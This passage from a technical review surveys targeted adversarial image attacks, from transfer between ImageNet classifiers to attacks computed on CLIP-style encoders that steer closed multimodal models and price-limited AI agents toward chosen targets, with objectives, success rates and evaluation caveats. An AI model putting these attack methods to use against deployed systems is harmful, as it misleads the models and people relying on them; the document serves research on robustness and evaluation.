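| HermesSim | 28% → 29% | 15% → 76% | 18% → 10% |
| Zeek | 72% → 56% | 11% → 14% | 65% → 41% |

The training blocked different attack goals on different models. After training, GMN rejected the target but still missed the original half the time. HermesSim recognised the original but ranked the target as highly as before, so many of its mimicry cases became confusion. For an analyst searching for a known flaw, HermesSim improved far more than its modest drop in mimicry suggests, because the flawed original now appears in the results. For a system that approves any function resembling a trusted one, the training made no difference on HermesSim.

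Sauger and colleagues describe the effect on HermesSim less favourably, and the improvement in recognising the original is 52 points in their discussion but 61 in their table. They also report that Zeek lost much of its general ability to separate matching from non-matching pairs. The published loss of 0.56, on a scale from 0 to 1, cannot be right as described, because Zeek scored only 0.10 under attack before the extra training.

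The retrained models were tested on the same kind of alterations as those in their training data. Kelpie never queries the victim model, so it does not adapt when the model changes. An attacker with query access could search for new alterations against the retrained model, but Sauger and colleagues did not test this.

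## Transfer experiments: does the chosen target survive a change of model?

A targeted attack transfers from the surrogate to the victim only if the victim makes the particular error that the attacker planned. Most explanations of why transfer fails come from experiments on image classifiers, where the target is a label. The strongest recent attacks instead use image–text encoders, which are similarity models.

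### The first large measurements

In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-Box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) tested targeted transfer on five classifiers trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes. They took 100 photographs that all five classified correctly and gave each a target label far in meaning from the true one. The model used to alter the photographs always assigned the target label, but the other models did so between 0% and 4% of the time, and larger alterations did not raise that rate. Untargeted alterations made another model misclassify the photographs about 80% of the time.

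Liu and colleagues suspected that an image that fools several models at once is more likely to fool one more. They therefore computed each image on four of the five models together and tested it on the fifth. With p for the probability that a model gives the target label, the targeted attack minimises

loss = −log( average of p over the four models )

The table compares this with the average result of attacks computed on each of the four possible surrogates alone. The targeted columns give the percentage of images that received the target label, and the untargeted columns the percentage that received any wrong label.

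| Victim | Targeted, one surrogate | Targeted, four surrogates | Untargeted, one surrogate | Untargeted, four surrogates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 2.5 | 38 | 74.3 | 100 |
| ResNet-101 | 1.5 | 43 | 78.0 | 99 |
| ResNet-50 | 1.5 | 46 | 77.5 | 98 |
| VGG-16 | 1.3 | 24 | 80.0 | 94 |
| GoogLeNet | 1.0 | 11 | 88.5 | 95 |

Attacking an ensemble made targeted transfer possible, but targeted attacks still transferred far less reliably than untargeted ones. They also required larger changes to the images, with a root-mean-square change of about 30 brightness levels out of 255, compared with 17 for untargeted attacks. Targeted attacks worked best on the three ResNets, each of which had two closely related models among the surrogates.

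Attacks on Clarifai, a commercial service whose model and list of labels were unknown to the attackers, also caused errors more often than they produced the chosen target. Of the targeted images computed on four models, 76% led the service to return labels unrelated to the true content, but only 18% produced labels close to the target. For images computed on VGG-16 alone, the figures were 57% and 2%. Liu and colleagues judged these matches by eye.

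### Gradients disagree, and target regions are small

Differences between the models' gradients are part of the explanation. Liu and colleagues found that the gradients of different models on the same photograph were almost perpendicular. A small change in the direction that most helps an attacker on one model therefore has almost no effect on another.

Combining models does not fix this by itself. The average of four mutually perpendicular gradients of equal length has a cosine of 0.5 with each of them, but it is still perpendicular to a fifth model's gradient if that gradient is perpendicular to all four. The gradients at the starting image therefore cannot explain why ensemble attacks transfer, or why untargeted attacks transfer so well.

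Liu and colleagues changed one photograph of an anemone fish along two directions, VGG-16's gradient and a random direction perpendicular to it, and mapped the label that each of five models gave. The region with the correct label had nearly the same outline on all five models, so a change that moved the image out of that region on one model usually did so on the others. Outside the region, the models gave different wrong labels. No model gave more than 21 of the 1,000 possible labels on this map, so almost every possible target was missing from it.

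A second map used the direction found by a targeted attack on four models. The regions with the target label lined up well across those four. The fifth model also had such a region with almost the same centre, but it was much smaller. An ensemble attack probably works by finding a place where the target regions of several models overlap, since a new model is then more likely to have one there too. The maps are based on only one photograph, so they illustrate this explanation but don't show how general it is.

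### Transfer between near-identical models

Transfer can be difficult even between models with the same architecture. In *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?*, Katzir and Elovici (2021) used models that shared an architecture and training data and differed only in the random numbers that training started from. They made 100 altered versions of each source image on one surrogate and tried them on 100 victims. They define a targeted transfer as one where the victim gives the same wrong label as the surrogate.

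On handwritten digits, 8% of attempts on average produced some wrong label and 2% produced the surrogate's wrong label. No digit had a targeted rate above 60%. On the small photographs of CIFAR-10, those averages were 36% and 23%. Both datasets have only ten classes, so chance agreement is more likely than on ImageNet.

A second surrogate, again differing only in its random start, often produced different outcomes. Excluding images that fooled no victim, the two surrogates' results agreed 14% of the time for the targeted goal and 27% for the untargeted one. An attacker who tests an image on a copy of the victim's design therefore learns little about whether it will work on the victim.

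These rates are probably lower than a determined attacker would achieve. Katzir and Elovici used an attack that moves each image just across the surrogate's boundary, so a slight shift in the boundary undoes the error. Pushing the image further across would let the error survive larger shifts. Their conclusion that transfer is a minor threat applies to attackers who cannot risk a failure, such as a person trying to walk past an airport camera unrecognised.

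### Shrinking gradients and the pull of the true class

In *Towards Transferable Targeted Attack*, Li, Deng and colleagues attributed part of the transfer problem to how attacks search for a perturbation. Targeted attacks on classifiers usually minimise cross-entropy, which is −log p, where p is the probability the surrogate gives the target label. The gradient with respect to the target's score is p − 1, so its magnitude shrinks as the attack succeeds on the surrogate. At p = 0.99, it is a hundredth of its maximum.

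This matters because many attacks use momentum. They rescale each new gradient to a standard size, add it to a running total and step in the direction of the total. Late in the search, the new gradients carry little information and the old total dominates, so successive steps become nearly identical. A fixed direction suits an untargeted attack, which only has to move away from the original, but a targeted attack still has to find the target's region.

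Li and colleagues replaced cross-entropy with a distance that grows steeply near its goal. The Poincaré distance between two points u and v inside a ball of radius 1 is

d(u, v) = arccosh( 1 + 2‖u − v‖² / ((1 − ‖u‖²)(1 − ‖v‖²)) )

Here u contains the surrogates' scores for all the classes, rescaled to fit inside the ball, and v is a point just inside the edge that represents the target label. If u points at v and has length r, the distance falls at a rate of 2 / (1 − r²) as r grows. That rate is 2.7 at r = 0.5 and 100.5 at r = 0.99. In a test on ten photographs, the gradient rose only mildly during the attack, while under cross-entropy it fell. The rise was probably mild because scores spread over a thousand classes keep u well away from the edge.

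The second problem was that nothing in the usual objective makes the image leave its true class. An image can reach the target label on the surrogate and still be close enough to the true class for another model to classify it correctly. Li and colleagues therefore added a triplet term:

max( 0, D(scores, target label) − D(scores, true label) + margin )

where D is 1 minus the absolute cosine. This has the same form as FaceNet's triplet loss, with the model's scores as the anchor, the target label as the positive and the true label as the negative. It operates on class scores rather than embeddings.

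They tested both changes on six ImageNet classifiers, computing each adversarial image on five and testing it on the sixth, with a perturbation budget of 16 over 20 steps. The average targeted success rate rose from 29.1% with cross-entropy to 35.9% with the Poincaré distance, and to 38.0% when the triplet term was added. With the distance alone, the unseen model gave more images their true label than with cross-entropy, but adding the triplet term reversed this.

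### More steps and a simpler objective

Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020) later showed in *On Success and Simplicity* that much of this advantage depended on stopping the search early. Untargeted attacks reached their best transfer rate within a few steps, while targeted attacks needed many more, and most earlier experiments had allowed both kinds 20 steps or fewer.

They also tried the simplest objective, raising the raw score that the classifier gives the target before it converts scores into probabilities. The objective's gradient with respect to that score never shrinks. The table gives targeted success rates in percent at a budget of 16. In the ensemble columns, each victim model is closely related to some of the surrogates.

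| Objective | Ensemble, 20 steps | Ensemble, 100 steps | ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, 300 steps | DenseNet-121 to ResNet-50, 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 51.6 | 87.7 | 42.6 | 19.4 |
| Poincaré and triplet | 56.8 | 84.4 | 54.7 | 14.7 |
| Raw target score | 57.8 | 88.1 | 72.5 | 43.7 |

The Poincaré and triplet objective beat cross-entropy on the ensemble by 5 points with 20 steps but trailed it by 3 points with 100. In transfers between single models, its advantage depended on the surrogate. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the objective's growing gradients make the search overshoot. *On Single-Model Transferable Targeted Attacks* similarly describes vanishing gradients under cross-entropy and amplified gradients under the Poincaré and triplet objective.

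*Logit Margin Matters* (2023) examines the target's lead over the other classes on the surrogate. The lead grows quickly and then levels off under cross-entropy and under the Poincaré and triplet objective, but it keeps growing under the raw-score objective. A larger lead should survive a larger disagreement between models, which would explain why the raw-score objective transfers better.

Even this objective failed for some pairs of models. Images computed on VGG-16 reached the target on other models at most 13.2% of the time, and no single surrogate exceeded 9.4% against the classifier Inception-v3.

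The choice of target also mattered. For each photograph, Zhao and colleagues ranked the classes by their scores before the attack. With the raw-score objective, 83.8% of attacks succeeded when the target was the second-ranked class and 52.8% when it was the last of the thousand. With cross-entropy, the rate fell from 89.9% to 25.1%. A study that used only the easiest targets would therefore have favoured cross-entropy, which does worst on the hardest ones.

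They also submitted 100 targeted images to Google's commercial image-recognition service, which returns up to ten labels. A targeted attack counted as a success if the target or a class with a similar meaning was among them. Images made with the raw-score objective succeeded 18% of the time. The true label was missing from the list for the same images 51% of the time, so the gap between targeted and untargeted success remained large on a system whose design the attackers did not know.

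### Feature-space attacks and trained generators

Another explanation for poor transfer is that the search fits the details of the surrogate's final decision boundary, which other models do not share. The feature distribution attack therefore acts on the layers before that boundary. For each target class and each chosen layer, the attackers train a small classifier to recognise the features of the target class. If F is the vector of features at that layer, the attack minimises

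loss = J( F(x + δ), target ) − η × ‖F(x + δ) − F(x)‖ / ‖F(x)‖

where J is that classifier's error on the target and η is a weight. The first term pulls the features towards the target class, and the second pushes them away from those of the original image. The attack thus combines a targeted and an untargeted aim, as the triplet term does.

Zhao and colleagues compared a four-layer version of the feature attack with simpler attacks. All of them started from random noise, with no limit on the change. When transferred from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, the feature attack succeeded 65.8% of the time, compared with 69.3% for cross-entropy, 84.1% for the raw-score objective and 88.1% for the Poincaré and triplet objective. Because there was no source photograph to preserve, the test shows how well each method produces the target but gives little evidence of how well it hides the target in another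 image.

TTP, a generative attack, trains a separate network for each target class. The network learns to perturb images so that they resemble the class as a whole, as measured by the surrogate, and also reproduce how images of the class relate to their neighbours. Once trained, the network can alter any photograph in one pass. The next table compares TTP with the raw-score attack on ten target classes, again in percent.

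| Budget and surrogates | Generator, DenseNet-121 | Raw score, DenseNet-121 | Generator, VGG-16 | Raw score, VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16, ResNet-50 | 79.6 | 75.9 | 78.6 | 72.5 |
| 16, four ResNets | 92.9 | 99.4 | 89.6 | 97.7 |
| 8, ResNet-50 | 37.5 | 44.5 | 46.7 | 46.8 |
| 8, four ResNets | 63.2 | 92.6 | 66.2 | 87.0 |

The generator outperforms the direct search only with one surrogate and the larger budget. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a tighter budget weakens the generator more because it draws clear patterns of the target class, which need larger perturbations. Adding surrogates helps the direct search more than the generator. The direct search's 99.4% success rate counts only cases where the victim gave the one chosen label out of a thousand. Targeted transfer between classifiers can therefore be almost perfect when the attacker has several good surrogates.

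### Features that several models share

When Zhao and colleagues removed the limit on how much the attack could change an image, traces of the target object became visible. They concluded that targeted transfer depends on features that different models learn and people can recognise. An untargeted attack can rely on fragile features, which help a model classify images but can be reversed by a tiny change.

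This suggests computing the attack on a slightly robust surrogate, a model that has had mild adversarial training. Such a model no longer relies on the most fragile features, so its gradients should point towards sturdier ones that other models are more likely to share. The training has to be mild because stronger adversarial training lowers accuracy, and if a surrogate recognises the target class poorly, its gradients are a poor guide towards that class.

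Li and colleagues tested this only indirectly. They attacked three adversarially trained victims using eight surrogates, two of which were also adversarially trained. Their full method reached the target only 1.2% to 1.5% of the time. Smoothing the gradients, so that the attack depended less on the exact position of each pattern, raised this to between 8.4% and 18.1%. Including some robust surrogates was therefore not enough to defeat robust victims. The test does not show whether a slightly robust surrogate helps against ordinary models, or how many of these successes were due to the robust surrogates.

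### From class labels to embeddings

All the numbers so far in this section concern classifiers. Some of the lessons apply to similarity models because the two kinds of model have much of their mathematics in common. A typical classifier computes its score for label t as

score = w · f(x) + b

where f(x) is the vector of features in its last layer, and w and b are fixed numbers for that label. Raising the score moves the features towards w, much as a targeted attack on a similarity model moves an embedding towards the target's. If both vectors have length 1 and b is zero, the score is exactly their cosine similarity. The success of the raw-score objective is therefore a good reason to expect direct similarity objectives to transfer well, given enough steps.

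Shrinking gradients are less of a problem with a cosine objective. Cross-entropy gradients shrink because the target's probability approaches 1, and the cosine objective contains no probabilities. The slope of the cosine with respect to the angle has magnitude equal to the sine of the angle, which is 0.95 at a cosine of 0.3 and 0.14 at a cosine of 0.99. The gradient therefore stays strong up to typical match thresholds and fades only close to a perfect match.

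When an adversarial image fails to leave its true class, it matters more for similarity models, because a match threshold allows one image to match both the true person and the target. In the face experiments, adversarial images did match both people on unseen models. The combined objective tested in those experiments resembles Li and colleagues' triplet term.

Transferring a targeted attack between similarity models poses a difficulty that classifiers do not have, because the models share no coordinates and each computes its own embedding of the target. Two ImageNet classifiers, by contrast, share a list of labels. The attack transfers only if the altered source is also close to the target in the victim model's embedding space. Evidence from classifiers cannot establish how often that happens.

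### Attacks computed on image–text encoders

Multimodal language models, which answer questions about images, usually contain an image encoder that turns the picture into vectors for the language model. Many developers build on CLIP, an encoder trained to place an image close to its caption. Anyone can download CLIP and compute its gradients, whereas outsiders can see only a closed model's answers. An attacker can therefore alter a source photograph so that CLIP's vector for it is close to the vector for a target photograph, then ask a closed model to describe the result.

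Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, used five surrogates, three versions of CLIP and two other models. In outline, their attack minimises

loss = (1 − cosine of the whole-image embeddings) + 2 × (average distance between matched parts)

For the second term, the attack groups each encoder's vectors for small image patches into ten clusters. It pairs the source's clusters with the target's to minimise the total distance, and gives less influence to clusters that pair poorly. It also averages the gradient over copies with different brightness and colour balance, and gives more weight to encoders on which the match is improving.

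They paired 1,000 source photographs with 1,000 random targets and allowed a perturbation budget of 16. The table gives the targeted success rates, in percent, on 12 victim models.

| Open model | Success | Closed model | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 82.1 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 82.3 | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 78.9 |
| InternVL3-14B | 91.0 | GPT-5.5 | 69.6 |
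| InternVL3-78B | 87.1 | GPT-5.4 | 67.2 |
| MiniCPM-o-2.6 | 86.6 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.4 |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 88.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 82.2 |
| Average | 86.3 | Average | 75.0 |

One of the surrogates was a small InternVL3 model, so the two InternVL3 victims came from the same family as a model used to craft the attack. In August 2026, Jia and colleagues repeated the test on five newer commercial models. The results averaged 66.7% and ranged from 55.7% on GPT-5.6 Luna to 81.2% on Gemini 3.7 Flash.

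The objective made a large difference. On the six closed models in the table, earlier attacks with the same surrogates, budget and number of steps had average success rates between 0.1% and 58.9%. When Jia and colleagues removed parts of their own attack in a test on 100 pairs, success on the closed models fell from 85.5% to 69.2% without the matching of image parts, and to 67.5% without the changes of brightness and colour. These 100 pairs must have been easier than average, since the same attack on the same models reached only 75.0% on all 1,000. Jia and colleagues also chose the attack's settings on samples of 100 pairs, so the results from the full set are the better guide.

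In the same study, Jia and colleagues also analyze the disagreement between gradients mathematically. They prove that one step of their part-matching, in its basic form, helps more on the victim than giving every pair of parts equal weight. They assume that making correct pairs more alike on the surrogate also improves the match on the victim, and that making wrong pairs more alike does not. They state that the proof does not show whether any closed model meets this condition.

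*Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes the attack most similar in method. It aims at a coarse version of the target first and adds detail in stages. It also matches intermediate layers, chosen because their gradients agree with the gradient of the overall objective. Without those layers, average success on five models fell from 81.4% to 62.8%. Matching intermediate layers applies the idea behind feature-space attacks to encoders, and it works better than the earlier version did on classifiers.

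The number and type of surrogates still matter. *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (2026) attacks AI agents that have to respect a price limit. Attacks computed on one surrogate succeeded against GPT-4o 13% to 16% of the time. Using two surrogates raised this to 41%, but using four raised it only to 45%. These figures are rounded, and the study calls them descriptive. When the attack moved from CLIP to other image encoders, success fell from 82% to between 39% and 52%. Much of the transfer may depend on how closely the victim's encoder resembles CLIP.

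### Are some pairs easier?

Jia and colleagues also checked whether their attack succeeded more often when the source and target were already similar. On all 12 models, successful pairs had a slightly higher average CLIP similarity before the attack than failed pairs. On the closed models, the average was 0.475 for successful pairs and 0.466 for failed pairs. They describe this as an association rather than a causal effect because they sorted the pairs by outcome after the attack.

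The small difference contrasts with the strong effect of target rank on classifiers. One possible reason is that random photographs are all about equally unlike the source, whereas the classifier experiments compared targets ranging from the most plausible wrong class to the least plausible. Assigning each source several targets at chosen levels of similarity could test this explanation.

Nearly all the recent evidence also uses the same source images. Both encoder studies, *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026), and the classifier studies by Li and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues use 1,000 photographs prepared for the 2017 contest that Kurakin and colleagues describe. If those photographs are unusually easy or hard to alter, all these results are biased in the same way.

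### Judged resemblance instead of an exact match

Success on a multimodal model is measured differently from success on a classifier. Jia and colleagues asked each victim model to describe the altered image and the target image in no more than 25 words. GPT-4o then scored the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1, and a score of at least 0.5 counted as a success. GPT-4o's instructions defined scores from 0.5 to 0.7 as the same subject with missing details or from a different perspective. The 75.0% success rate on closed models therefore measures how often GPT-4o judged the two descriptions similar enough to pass this threshold.

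Wang and colleagues used nearly the same test and also reported results for stricter thresholds. Their rate of 92.5% on GPT-4o is the highest either study reported for a closed model on the full 1,000 pairs. The table shows how the rates (in percent) fall as the threshold gets stricter.

| Required score | GPT-4o | Average of six open models |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 92.5 | 87.7 |
| 0.6 | 81.4 | 72.4 |
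| 0.7 | 73.7 | 64.1 |
| 0.8 | 54.3 | 44.5 |
| 0.9 | 20.6 | 18.7 |

Average success across the six commercial models fell from 75.1% at a threshold of 0.5 to 30.5% at 0.8. The altered images usually convey the target's subject but seldom enough detail for a nearly identical description. The test itself probably causes some of the fall at 0.9, since two short descriptions of similar pictures can differ in wording and emphasis.

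The two studies share an author and agree closely where they overlap. An earlier attack that both re-ran on GPT-5.4 succeeded 39.0% of the time in one and 38.3% in the other. Neither study reports how often the altered image loses its original content, so their results don't show the gap between targeted and untargeted success rates. The scoring instructions tell GPT-4o to keep the score high when one description contains extra information that doesn't contradict the other. If the target is a bus and the source is a dog, a description of a dog beside a bus could therefore count as a success.

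## Independent checks: does matching the target in one encoder carry over to other systems?

With an encoder that handles both pictures and words, an attacker can target a phrase, such as "a photo of an elephant", instead of a photograph or a stored code. The attack alters a photograph to maximise the cosine similarity between its embedding and the phrase's embedding, so a high similarity doesn't show that any other system would detect an elephant in the photograph.

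### Images and texts in one space

CLIP, a surrogate in the attacks on closed multimodal models, contains one network for images and another for texts. Both produce embeddings of length 1 in the same space, so a photograph and a sentence have a cosine similarity. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, set out how CLIP learns from batches of images with captions. The loss for one image is

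loss = −log( exp(s_own / T) / Σ exp(s / T) )

where s_own is the image's cosine with its own caption, the sum runs over all captions in the batch, and T is a constant that ends up at 0.01. A second loss compares each caption with all the images. Suppose an image has a cosine of 0.30 with its own caption and 0.20 with the only other caption. Dividing by T turns the lead of 0.10 into 10, and the loss is about 0.00005. Raising the correct cosine from 0.30 towards 1 would therefore improve the loss by almost nothing.

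This allows the separation that Liang and colleagues named the modality gap. CLIP places images in one narrow region of the sphere and texts in another. For 5,000 image–caption pairs, the centres of the two regions were 0.82 apart. *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026) describes the same gap in CLIP-style models generally.

Researchers still disagree about what causes the modality gap. Liang and colleagues trace it to the two networks' random initial parameters, which put their embeddings in different regions before training begins. In *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?* (2026), Chowers, Barzelay and colleagues prove under simplifying assumptions that training then flattens each region along the line between them and matches images to captions only in the other directions. *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) attributes the gap to contrastive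 training itself, because a gap remained in experiments that removed the other suggested causes.

Because of the gap, the embeddings of a photograph and a correct description of it are not very similar. *Adversarial Attacks to Multi-Modal Models* (Dou, Hu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from ImageBind, an encoder that extends CLIP to sound and other kinds of input. A real photograph of a tiger had a cosine similarity of only 0.29 with the words "A huge tiger", while randomly chosen ImageNet photographs averaged 0.42 with a computer-generated picture of a tiger.

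### High similarity without recognition

Zhang, Jha and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Illusions in Multi-Modal Embeddings*, altered ImageNet photographs to match random text labels in ImageBind. With a perturbation budget of 16, the average cosine similarity between the photographs and their target text rose from 0.09 to 0.96, compared with 0.29 between photographs and their correct labels. They then ran a separate image classifier on the altered photographs and on pictures that an image generator produced from their embeddings.

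| Picture given to the classifier | Original label | Target label |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered photograph | 85% | 0% |
| Altered photograph | 77% | 0% |
| Generated from the unaltered photograph's embedding | 42% | 0% |
| Generated from the altered photograph's embedding | 0% | 64% |

The generator takes the attacked encoder's embedding as input, so it inherits the encoder's error. The classifier, which takes the photograph directly, never predicted the target label. It gave the original label almost as often as before, so the alteration also largely failed as an untargeted attack on this classifier.

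Yang and Zhou (2026), in *Does Target Alignment Mean Target Recovery?*, separate four claims that tend to be confused when similarity is high. An attack may raise the similarity in the attacked encoder, make an independent model recognise the target, change the output of a downstream system, or make people perceive the target. Evidence for one does not establish the next. The four claims are also not ordered by difficulty, since the Illusions attack changed the generated pictures without making the classifier recognise anything new.

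### A recognition test with controls

Yang and Zhou (October 2026) studied when a higher similarity in the attacked encoder goes with recognition by an independent model. They attacked six encoders: plain CLIP, four adversarially trained versions of CLIP (FARE, TeCoA, PMG and TRADES), and SigLIP, which is trained with a different loss. The attack raises a photograph's similarity to the target text and lowers its similarity to the text for its true class. They attacked each encoder with budgets of 4, 16 and 64, using 300 photograph-target pairs per case.

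The main judge was ResNet-50, an ordinary ImageNet classifier, which differs from the attacked encoders in design and training. With z for the judge's raw score for a class, they calculate

margin of a class = z − log( average of exp(z) over all other classes )

evidence = change in the target's margin − average change in the margins of 16 random classes

Suppose the photograph shows a dog and the target is a teapot. Before the attack, the judge's score is 15 for the dog and 2 for every other class. Afterwards it is 12 for the dog, 5 for the teapot and still 2 for the rest. The teapot's margin rises by about 6, but about 3 of this comes from the dog's lower score, which raises the margins of unrelated classes by the same amount. Subtracting their rise leaves an evidence score of 3, the increase in the teapot's own score. The judge would still label the picture a dog, but the teapot's probability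 relative to an unrelated class is now about 20 times what it was before the attack.

The random classes are a negative control, because an alteration that merely disrupts the judge's output should score near zero. For a positive control, Yang and Zhou blended the source photographs with real photographs of the target class. Evidence for the target rose steadily as the target photograph's share of the blend increased. They set the reference level at 5.37, the average score for equal blends of the two photographs. On a separate set of images, equal blends scored 5.71 and raised the share of images with the target among the judge's top five labels by 32 percentage points.

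The table shows the results for all six encoders. The last two columns are for the largest budget.

| Attacked encoder | Evidence, budget 4 | Evidence, budget 16 | Evidence, budget 64 | Target in judge's top five | Cosine with target text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP | 0.08 | 0.29 | 0.35 | 1.3% | 0.28 |
| Plain CLIP | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.66 | 2.0% | 0.49 |
| FARE | 0.33 | 2.31 | 3.29 | 18.0% | 0.38 |
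| TRADES | 0.37 | 2.87 | 4.30 | 21.3% | 0.32 |
| PMG | 0.39 | 3.07 | 4.90 | 26.3% | 0.32 |
| TeCoA | 0.28 | 2.97 | 4.98 | 26.7% | 0.32 |

A separate run on plain CLIP, FARE and TeCoA produced the highest score, 5.24 for TeCoA at a budget of 64. No case in either run reached the reference score of 5.37, but the shortfall is too small to settle the matter, because a repeat of the half-and-half blend on other photographs scored only 4.65. If 4.65 were the reference, three of the 27 cases would pass, all at a budget of 64. Yang and Zhou call those three inconclusive. A budget of 64 is also very large, since it lets each pixel change by up to a quarter of the full brightness range.

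The difference between robust and plain encoders is much clearer. In all eight planned comparisons at budgets of 16 and 64, attacks on a robust encoder produced more evidence than attacks on plain CLIP, by 1.8 to 4.5 points. This fits the idea that robust surrogates direct an attack towards features that other models share. The study did not test that explanation, and the published encoders it compared may differ in more than robustness.

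### When similarity predicts recognition

On plain CLIP, the attack reached the highest similarity of all six encoders, but the judge found little evidence of the target. Among plain CLIP, FARE and TeCoA, higher similarity went with less evidence. Yang and Zhou predicted that this pattern would hold for all six, but SigLIP had both the lowest similarity and the least evidence, and the correlation between the two across all six was 0.03. Cosine similarities from different encoders, such as 0.49 and 0.32, therefore can't be compared as measures of success.

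Within a single encoder, the gain in similarity was sometimes correlated with the amount of evidence the attack produced. Yang and Zhou ranked the photographs by how much the attack raised their similarity to the target and by how much evidence it produced. The two rankings correlated at 0.24 to 0.51 on the robust encoders and at −0.04 to 0 on plain CLIP. Part of this difference may arise because evidence varied less on plain CLIP, which makes a correlation harder to detect.

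Even on robust encoders, a correlation of this size leaves much unexplained. In a later analysis, Yang and Zhou predicted whether the target would enter the judge's top five. Predictions from the encoder and the budget alone scored 0.829, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Adding the gain in similarity raised the score to 0.839.

A longer search for similarity also failed to produce much more evidence. On plain CLIP at a budget of 64, replacing the study's own 20-step attack with 100 steps of projected gradient descent raised the cosine similarity from 0.49 to 0.63 but lowered the evidence from 0.75 to 0.61. On TeCoA at the same budget, similarity rose from 0.32 to 0.45 while evidence fell from 5.02 to 4.59. The longer search produced more evidence only on TeCoA at a budget of 16, where it rose from 3.16 to 3.46.

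These findings cover photographs from 100 ImageNet classes, and five of the six encoders are versions of the same CLIP network. A second judge ranked the encoders in the same order at the two larger budgets, but its design resembles that of the attacked encoders. The study did not test captions, search results or human perception. The study's reference level is a reproducible benchmark, but nobody has shown that an attack becomes useful or harmful there.

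### Why a ranking needs only a lead

CLIP can classify a photograph without further training by comparing it with texts such as "a photo of a dog" and choosing the most similar one. To make it choose the target, an attack only has to make the photograph more similar to the target text than to the others. Zhang, Jha and colleagues showed that this can take little similarity, in an attack on ImageBind that used only queries. They stopped once the classification was wrong, at an average cosine similarity of 0.26, which is lower than that between genuine photographs and their labels. The attack succeeded in classification 98% of the time, but none of the pictures generated from the embeddings received the target label. When the search continued for 100,000 queries, the cosine similarity rose to 0.37 and 38% of the generated pictures received the target label.

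The modality gap helps to explain the difference. Let g be the direction from the centre of the image embeddings to the centre of the text embeddings. The cosine between an image embedding v and a text embedding t then splits into two parts:

v·t = (v·g)(t·g) + content part

The content part is the similarity in all other directions. If every text has the same position along g, the first part is the same for all of them and doesn't affect their order. Suppose t·g = 0.5 for all texts, and the content part is 0.45 for the target and 0.35 for the runner-up. An image on the image side, at v·g = −0.4, has a cosine of 0.25 with the target and 0.15 with the runner-up. For an image on the text side, at v·g = 0.4, the cosines are 0.65 and 0.55. The target leads by 0.10 in both cases, but a system with a match threshold of 0.5 would reject both texts for the first image and accept both for the second.

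Chowers and colleagues prove that shifting all the candidates along a direction in which they don't vary leaves every nearest neighbour unchanged. On real encoders the texts do vary slightly along g, so they first removed that component from the shift. Moving the texts closer to the images in this way left accuracy unchanged and made the results more stable under random noise. They did not test it as a defence against targeted attacks. Simpler ways of narrowing the gap have sometimes made models less accurate, according to *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025).

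Instead of comparing an image embedding with a list of candidates, a caption generator uses a small network to convert the embedding into input for a language model. This network is usually trained on embeddings of real photographs, so an embedding on the text side of the embedding space may be unlike anything in its training data. *Connect, Collapse, Corrupt* (2024) tested a captioner on embeddings shifted away from those it was trained on, and concluded that embeddings need to be aligned between training and use.

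### GapAttack and the position along the gap

Sawai and Zhou (2026), in *GapAttack*, add this position to the objective. Their attack maximises

cosine with the target text + λ × (t·g − v·g)

where v is the altered photograph's embedding. The added term rewards a small v·g, which keeps the embedding on the image side. Sawai and Zhou chose λ so that altered photographs had the same average position along g as unaltered ones. They needed only the encoder for this, and no captioner.

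They tested each part of the objective on 350 photographs with random targets and a budget of 32. A caption counted as a success if, out of 1,000 class names, the target was among the ten closest to it. The two captioners in the table were trained on different collections of captioned photographs, MS-COCO and Conceptual Captions. Figures are success rates in percent.

| Objective | Classification | MS-COCO captioner | Conceptual Captions captioner |
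|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity only | 100.0 | 44.0 | 55.7 |
| Similarity and a random direction | 99.7 | 37.1 | 48.6 |
| Similarity and position along the gap | 100.0 | 57.4 | 64.9 |

Classification showed no apparent change, but success rose by 13.4 points on one captioner and 9.2 on the other. The random direction made captioning worse, so the benefit doesn't come from just adding another term. Doubling λ also lowered the best result on the MS-COCO captioner.

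The captioners' training on photographs may explain part of this. When Sawai and Zhou pushed embeddings to the text side instead, success on these two captioners fell to 36.0% and 38.6%. They also tested a captioner trained on text embeddings. If familiarity were the only factor, its success rate should have been higher with embeddings on the text side, but it was 57.4% there and 72.0% on the image side.

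Splitting the cosine suggests another reason. With the numbers used above, a total cosine of 0.5 requires a content part of 0.7 on the image side but only 0.3 on the text side. So at the same similarity, an embedding on the image side contains more of what distinguishes the target from other texts. Moving towards texts in general raises the score without making the embedding any more like an elephant.

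Comparisons at equal similarity on ImageBind support this, although they used only 100 photographs. At a cosine of 0.5, the added term raised the success rate from 44% to 49% for captioning and from 69% to 82% for image generation. At 0.7, it raised the rates from 45% to 56% and from 81% to 90%. When the altered photograph was used to search for similar photographs, the term helped at three of nine similarity levels and hurt at five.

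For each attack in the table, Sawai and Zhou reported results at the similarity level where it did best, which they could identify only after seeing the results. They also scored all captions with CLIP's text encoder, so the tests on CLIP were not fully independent. Compressing the altered photographs as JPEGs removed most of the added term's advantage. Average captioning success across five similarity levels was then 23.2% with the term and 23.4% without it.

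### Aiming at a picture or at many phrases

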